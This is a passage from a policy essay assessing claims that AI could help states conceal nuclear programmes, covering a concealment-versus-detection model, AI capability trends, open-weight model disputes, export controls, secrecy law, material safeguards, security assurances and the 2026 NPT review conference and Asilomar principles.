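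On this measure AI has since improved faster than in Allison and Herzog's fastest scenario. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Putting that rate into the model moves the crossing to about half a year after the start but raises the ten-year total only from 0.40 to 0.43, because the total cannot exceed 0.45 without opportunism.

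Progress looks less even on other kinds of work. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own account of the tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that measuring such abilities is becoming harder. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of the METR trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

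In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of task length are therefore not equal steps in ability. This matters for Allison and Herzog's model, even before considering uranium enrichment, because they treat a doubling in AI capability as a doubling in points on a scale where every point counts the same.

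AI also affects only part of a secret programme's work, so P should grow more slowly than AI does and level off sooner.

Allison and Herzog recognise this limit, which is why they gave P a ceiling. But they set the ceiling at 120, more than twice the detectors' score in 2025, and tested only values between 100 and 140. At any of these values, the proliferator overtakes the detectors long before the difficulty of getting material limits P. If the difficulty of getting material unnoticed kept P below 45, even transformative AI would produce fewer than 0.01 undetected attempts in ten years. There is no more evidence for a ceiling of 45 than for one of 120, but the history of enrichment makes a low ceiling at least as plausible, and the choice of ceiling determines whether AI matters.

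D has the opposite problem. It gains the same nine points in the standard case whether AI stalls or advances very rapidly. Yet AI that could rival a weapons design team would surely also help someone read shipping records and satellite images. Part of the danger in the fast scenario therefore comes from assuming that detectors don't benefit from faster AI progress.

The fast scenario can be roughly checked against the calendar. If we count from 26 September 2025, when Allison and Herzog published the article, the scenario has concealment overtaking detection in October 2026. AI has kept up the scenario's pace by METR's measure, but there is no public sign that hiding an enrichment plant has become easier than finding one. The lack of a public sign cannot refute the scenario, because a successful secret programme would leave none. For the same reason, the model would be hard to test even after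 concealment had overtaken detection.

### A heuristic, not a forecast

Allison and Herzog anticipate much of this criticism. They write that the index is "not intended as a predictive tool" but as a way to structure the analysis and compare policies. They use scenarios because they think nobody has the data to attach probabilities to the inputs. They also admit leaving out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, and that their mathematics assumes attempts are independent of one another, which real ones are not. Their online version of the model, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), lets users change the assumptions and repeats that it is not a forecast.

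This is a fair defence of the invented starting scores. A model with made-up numbers can be useful if its conclusions hold across a wide range of them, and one of Allison and Herzog's conclusions does, whatever the scores mean. When one side improves continuously and the other in steps, an upgrade is worth most if it arrives before the scores cross, and a large upgrade afterwards may be worth very little.

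The defence works less well for the percentages. Allison and Herzog state that their results are stable if the starting gap changes by 20 per cent. But if P starts at 14 instead of 20, which widens the gap from 30 points to 36, the crossing in the limited case moves from year 6.27 to about year 8.7, and the expected number of undetected attempts falls by nearly two-thirds, from 0.17 to about 0.06. The claim that a moonshot would cut the risk by 98 per cent depends on the same arbitrary scale, which has no units, so it would be a mistake to quote it in a budget request.

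## What governments and developers could do

Governments cannot use Allison and Herzog's model to decide how much to spend, but they have the same few options whatever values are put into it. They can search harder for secret programmes, restrict AI models, guard nuclear material, or try to give other governments less reason to want a bomb.

### Faster detection

Allison and Herzog's main proposal is a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative to keep detection ahead of concealment. It would bring together governments and their intelligence services, the IAEA, the test-ban organisation and technology companies. It could offer prizes or grants for AI inspection tools, develop new sensors, and get promising tools into use faster than usual. Standing teams would work out how new technology might help a secret programme, so that others could improve the detectors before anyone used the technology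 that way.

They also want the IAEA to review regularly whether to adopt newer techniques, such as wide-area environmental sampling, which looks for traces of nuclear material across a region. The Additional Protocol already provides for such sampling, but only once the agency's board has approved the procedures. In the meantime, groups of willing countries could try new tools on their own territory. This is probably the most practical suggestion, because a country with nothing to hide can let inspectors test a sensor without waiting for everyone else to agree.

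The initiative remains a proposal. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) still describes what AI "could" do for verification. For example, a digital twin, a detailed computer copy of a plant, could help inspectors prepare better questions before they arrive. The tools inspectors use today mostly help with sites they already know about.

Allison and Herzog give no budget. They say the cost would be modest compared with the losses prevented, but that could be said of almost anything that might prevent a nuclear war, and it does not help a finance ministry choose a figure. Even small sums have been hard to raise. The extra monitoring in Iran cost about €10 million a year and depended partly on donations. A handful of governments pay for most verification while every country benefits, so each has a reason to let others pay.

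Pan and Cheng propose a global tax on AI developers and users that would rise with a model's potential to help people make weapons of mass destruction. They compare the risk from AI to pollution, whose harm falls on the public instead of the producer or the customer. The tax would fund monitoring, and a company could earn credit by building tools for inspectors. But nobody can yet measure a model's nuclear risk well enough to tax it, and Pan and Cheng accept that such risks may be impossible to quantify. A developer that gives its weights away may also have few sales to tax.

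More money would not get inspectors into sites that a government has closed to them. Inspectors know where Iran's bombed enrichment sites are but still cannot get in. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the governments with the most to hide have the least reason to accept it. Iraq had to let inspectors go almost anywhere in 1991, but only because it had just lost a war. Extra funding would therefore probably achieve the most if spent on methods that do not need the suspect government's permission, such as satellite images and trade records.

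### Testing models before release

Restrictions on AI models are meant to stop them from supplying expertise, or to keep that expertise under a developer's control. Testing is the mildest of these measures, and Anthropic wants governments to require it for all sufficiently capable models, both open and hosted. The company lists cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend) as things to test for, but not nuclear weapons.

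Few developers of open models do much testing now. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation standards and reviews 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US Department of Commerce publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release. The assessment would warn people who defend computer networks, but it would not keep an open model from anyone, because thousands of people can download the weights in three days. CNAS also recommends a classified effort at the Department of Energy, whose nuclear weapons laboratories employ people who could judge a model's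 nuclear answers.

This dependence on classified knowledge is the main difficulty with testing AI models for nuclear risks. Anthropic says testing has to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. It thinks this may be possible for biology, because China does not want a man-made pandemic either. But the people who can judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons mostly work for nuclear-armed governments, and a Chinese company seems very unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American weapons laboratory, or an American company to a Chinese one. Each government would probably test its own country's models and tell the others very little.

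### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. The technology industry responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia and, later, OpenAI.

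The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose a ban. They argue that people defending computer systems need models as good as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find more faults than one company can. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

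These arguments work well for software, where a defender who finds a weakness can usually repair it, but much less well for nuclear weapons, which the letter does not mention. An inspector with the same model as a weapons programme still has to find the enrichment plant. Many signatories also sell chips, computing services or products built on open models, so they would lose money if the government restricted these models.

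Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest, because it sells access to hosted models that compete with open ones. It did not sign the letter, and critics accused it of trying to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control, but doubts that wide access to powerful models will necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and wants tests to settle the question. He also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and action against companies that copy a rival's model by training on its answers on an industrial scale.

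Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not improve security, because the people who misuse such models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This argument is even stronger for nuclear weapons, since a foreign government hiding an enrichment plant from the IAEA will not stop using a model just because American companies have to.

Others object to a ban for economic reasons. Brookings warns that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban to the high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* goes further, arguing that analysts who worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse have misunderstood the risks, and that an open ecosystem would find safety problems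 sooner.

The US government debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which signed the letter. Two years earlier, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department had also seen no need for restrictions at the time, Fortune (2024) reported. Deciding model by model, as CFG suggests, is still an option, but it requires good tests, and those barely exist for nuclear risk.

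### Export controls on models

Allison and Herzog want the Wassenaar Arrangement to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for proliferation. The arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on exports of conventional arms and of civil technology with military uses. Members agree on lists of goods to control, and each government applies the lists through its own laws.

It would be a weak tool for this purpose. China, which produces most of the best open models, is not a member. Russia is a member and could block new controls, because members decide by consensus. The lists also exempt technology and software already in the public domain, which probably includes models whose weights anyone can download. Governments could remove the exemption for AI, but they would then have to decide which models to control. That would be difficult, because almost any model that is good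 at physics and engineering could help a weapons programme.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but "only at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate, since controls on them make it harder to train a leading model. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so these controls would do more to slow AI developers than to stop a nuclear programme from using the models they publish.

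A government can control hosted models much more easily than open ones, as the United States showed in 2026. The White House put two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, under export controls that applied to all foreign nationals. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models completely, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Stimson objects that governments can use such measures as political leverage over companies, and that other countries now know the United States can cut off their access at will.

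R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that the episode helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives. If that is right, strict controls on hosted models could make nuclear misuse harder to notice, because they push users away from services a company can monitor and towards copies nobody can monitor.

### China's draft rules

China's decisions matter more than America's here. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown on open weights since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases have continued. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Wire China (2026). The options included barring public release.

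The proposal China published on 16 October was milder. It would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

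Under the exemption, the rules would not affect any model a weapons programme has already downloaded or could download today. Licensing could affect future releases, depending on how strictly officials apply it. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next major release, 19 days later.

CNAS's October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, considers what the draft means for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI that no foreign power controls. Many governments want open models for this reason, but so would a state with a secret nuclear programme, and no export rule can easily distinguish such a state from the others.

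If China stopped releasing its best models openly, that would affect proliferation more than anything Washington could do alone. But the best American open model is only a few months behind the best Chinese one, and copies of the Chinese models already released would remain in circulation.

### Can secrecy law cover what a model writes?

American secrecy law appears to offer an existing way to control dangerous answers from AI models, because it covers even weapon designs that private citizens work out for themselves. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce the nuclear material for them is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it.

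The government tested this power in 1979, when it obtained a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had used public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows officials to suppress such an article.

How the law applies to a language model is even less clear. A model might produce an accurate secret by combining public facts, and a developer without a security clearance would not know it had done so. The criminal penalties for disclosure depend largely on what a person intended or had reason to believe, a test that is hard to apply to an answer that nobody at the company wrote or read. Lawyers could also argue over whether a file of model weights contains information that a user can extract only by asking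 the right questions.

A strict reading of secrecy law might discourage American companies from publishing models with nuclear knowledge, but it might also discourage them from testing for that knowledge, for fear of creating secrets by accident. It would have little effect on a Chinese developer. Secrecy law is more useful for its original purpose of keeping test results and detailed designs inside government laboratories, where they cannot become training data for a public model.

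### Controls on material and equipment

Nuclear export controls and guards do not depend on how capable an AI model is. A supplier can refuse to sell a controlled machine whether an engineer or a chatbot suggested buying it. These measures address the weakest assumption in Allison and Herzog's claim, that a lack of expertise was what kept states from the bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members to attach safeguards when they supply nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a non-nuclear state. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose nearly 50 exporting countries include the United States, Russia and China, keeps shared lists of nuclear goods and of civil goods with nuclear uses. Many governments can also block an unlisted product if they suspect the buyer wants it for a weapon. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that Resolution 1540, the Security Council's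 2004 ban on helping non-state groups get nuclear weapons, also covers the risks from AI.

Physical protection means guarding nuclear material against theft and nuclear sites against sabotage. Since 2016 an amended convention has required its members to protect civil nuclear material and facilities at home, as well as shipments between countries. The convention does not cover military stocks.

The controls delay honest buyers and raise their costs. Developing countries have long complained that the controls hold back the peaceful technology the treaty promised them, and each new item on a control list gives them more reason to complain. Guards and secure buildings are expensive for as long as the material exists, so it is often better to get rid of it, for example by converting research reactors to fuel that is useless for a bomb.

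AI cannot replace uranium, but it could change this work. Shaw and colleagues warn that it might help non-state groups find weaknesses in civil nuclear facilities. In *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) also warn of attacks that combine hacking, physical force and false information. But language models could also help customs officers and exporters recognise suspicious orders. Allison and Herzog suggest building record-keeping into manufacturing machines, so that an inspector could check what a 3D printer had made. This would work only if most manufacturers took part.

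Kemp's history of centrifuges is the best argument against relying on these controls alone. It suggests that they only delay many countries, and AI might shorten the delay. Controls on equipment also do little about material that a country has already produced, and they cannot account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

### Giving governments less reason to want the bomb

Every step in Allison and Herzog's argument assumes a government that has decided to build a weapon. They think the faster AI improves, the more important it becomes to reduce governments' desire for one, because better detectors achieve less. They recommend "tailored security assurances", promises that address a particular country's fears.

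Alliances are the strongest form of assurance. The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea, several of which could build nuclear weapons. The recognised nuclear powers have also made weaker pledges, with various conditions, not to use nuclear weapons against treaty members that do not have them. Many of those members want the pledges to be legally binding.

A country that guarantees an ally's security has to do little until a crisis, when it may have to fight a war, so the ally may doubt the promise. Ukraine is the most damaging example. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave it assurances about its security and borders. Any government considering a similar bargain will remember that Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full invasion in 2022.

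Security assurances are hardest to offer to the states most likely to hide a nuclear programme, which are those that a great power regards as hostile. An alliance is not an option for most of these states. Iran would also have little reason to trust a promise from its main enemies, which have bombed it twice. Diplomacy can still work, as the 2015 agreement with Iran did for a few years, but each deal has to survive changes of government on both sides.

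The main diplomatic forum for these problems is the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2026 the treaty's members met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. A major reason was a dispute over a line declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the line, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

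Negotiators had already dropped or weakened much of the text that might have reassured non-nuclear states, including passages on binding security assurances and on a halt to producing fissile material (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the treaty if they themselves did not.

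The language on AI-related nuclear risks also disappeared from the final draft. According to InDepthNews, this language was about AI in the command and control of existing nuclear weapons, and only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. It did not cover AI helping a new country to get the bomb, so removing it did little direct harm to efforts against proliferation. The draft kept a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, but this had no effect because the conference adopted nothing. The next review is in 2031, probably too late to respond to a danger that Allison and Herzog expected within a few years of 2025.

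### The Asilomar meeting

Some specialists are no longer waiting for the treaty conferences to act. On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Herzog works, brought more than 100 people from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar in California. Scientists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering while that field was still new. The organisers wanted AI developers and weapons experts to agree on restraint before the technology became too widespread to restrict.

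In June the five-member secretariat adopted the seven principles set out in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Some are broad, such as protecting human survival, keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control, and including all countries in governing AI. Others deal more directly with proliferation. Developers should assess a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. AI used for verification must meet existing standards for explaining and checking evidence, and its owners must protect it so that it can't be used to evade detection. Governments that restrict access to dangerous capabilities should also try to reduce states' reasons for wanting them.

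Pairing restrictions with incentives is sensible, because a government that feels threatened will look for a way round any restriction. But the principles are not binding, do not mention open weights, and do not say how dangerous a model has to be before a developer should withhold it. The organisers say that several leading AI companies and multiple states have endorsed the need for the process to continue, which is a much smaller commitment than endorsing limits on their own models.

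Shaw and colleagues narrow the original claim when they describe the purpose of the process. They think the fear of a "bomb in a cave", in which AI lets terrorists or a weak state get past the practical barriers, should not dominate the field. They emphasise that a weapon still requires fissile material, precision manufacturing and testing. In their account, AI could eventually help technically advanced countries with the obstacles to weaponisation. They do not repeat the suggestion about covert enrichment, although Herzog is one of the three.

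The James Martin Center and two partners, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN's disarmament research institute, plan a second conference for April 2027. It would be most useful if it produced something companies could apply, such as a shared nuclear-risk test for AI models, graded by experts with security clearances, and a rule for what happens when a model fails.

### Restrict, detect or guard?

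Restricting open models works only if every leading developer does it, including the Chinese ones. Even then, it delays a nuclear programme that may take a decade by months or a few years, and it hardly affects states that can train their own models. Supporters of restriction believe that expertise is a serious obstacle and that AI will soon remove it. They also argue that because publication is irreversible, a government that waits for proof will act too late. Allison and Herzog support restriction if AI improves very fast.

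Pan and Cheng are closer to putting detection first. They think downloadable models have already made it impossible to monitor how people use them, so governments should use the same technology to help inspectors and customs officers. Allison and Herzog support this approach as long as AI improves at a moderate pace. It can help detect even secret programmes that never use AI, but it only warns outsiders, who must then agree on a response.

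Bajema and Zarka and the Frontier Model Forum all regard material as the main obstacle, which supports the view that material controls are enough, though it is a weaker claim. The cases of Libya and Iraq also support that view. It fits terrorist groups best, because they cannot make their own material. Export controls cannot take back what a state with an enrichment industry already has, so the view fits such a state worst, and only inspection and diplomacy can affect what the state does next.

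Much of the disagreement is about how many years AI can save a programme, and more evidence could narrow it. A trial showing that models can teach inexperienced engineers difficult practical work would strengthen the case for restricting them. So would unexpectedly fast progress with enrichment by a weak state.

Without such evidence, better detection and tighter control of material are the safer choices, because they would be useful even if Allison and Herzog are wrong about AI. Restrictions on open weights are hard to justify on nuclear grounds alone. The risks of biological attacks and hacking may justify them, since those attackers don't need an enrichment plant, and any protection against nuclear misuse would then take little extra effort.
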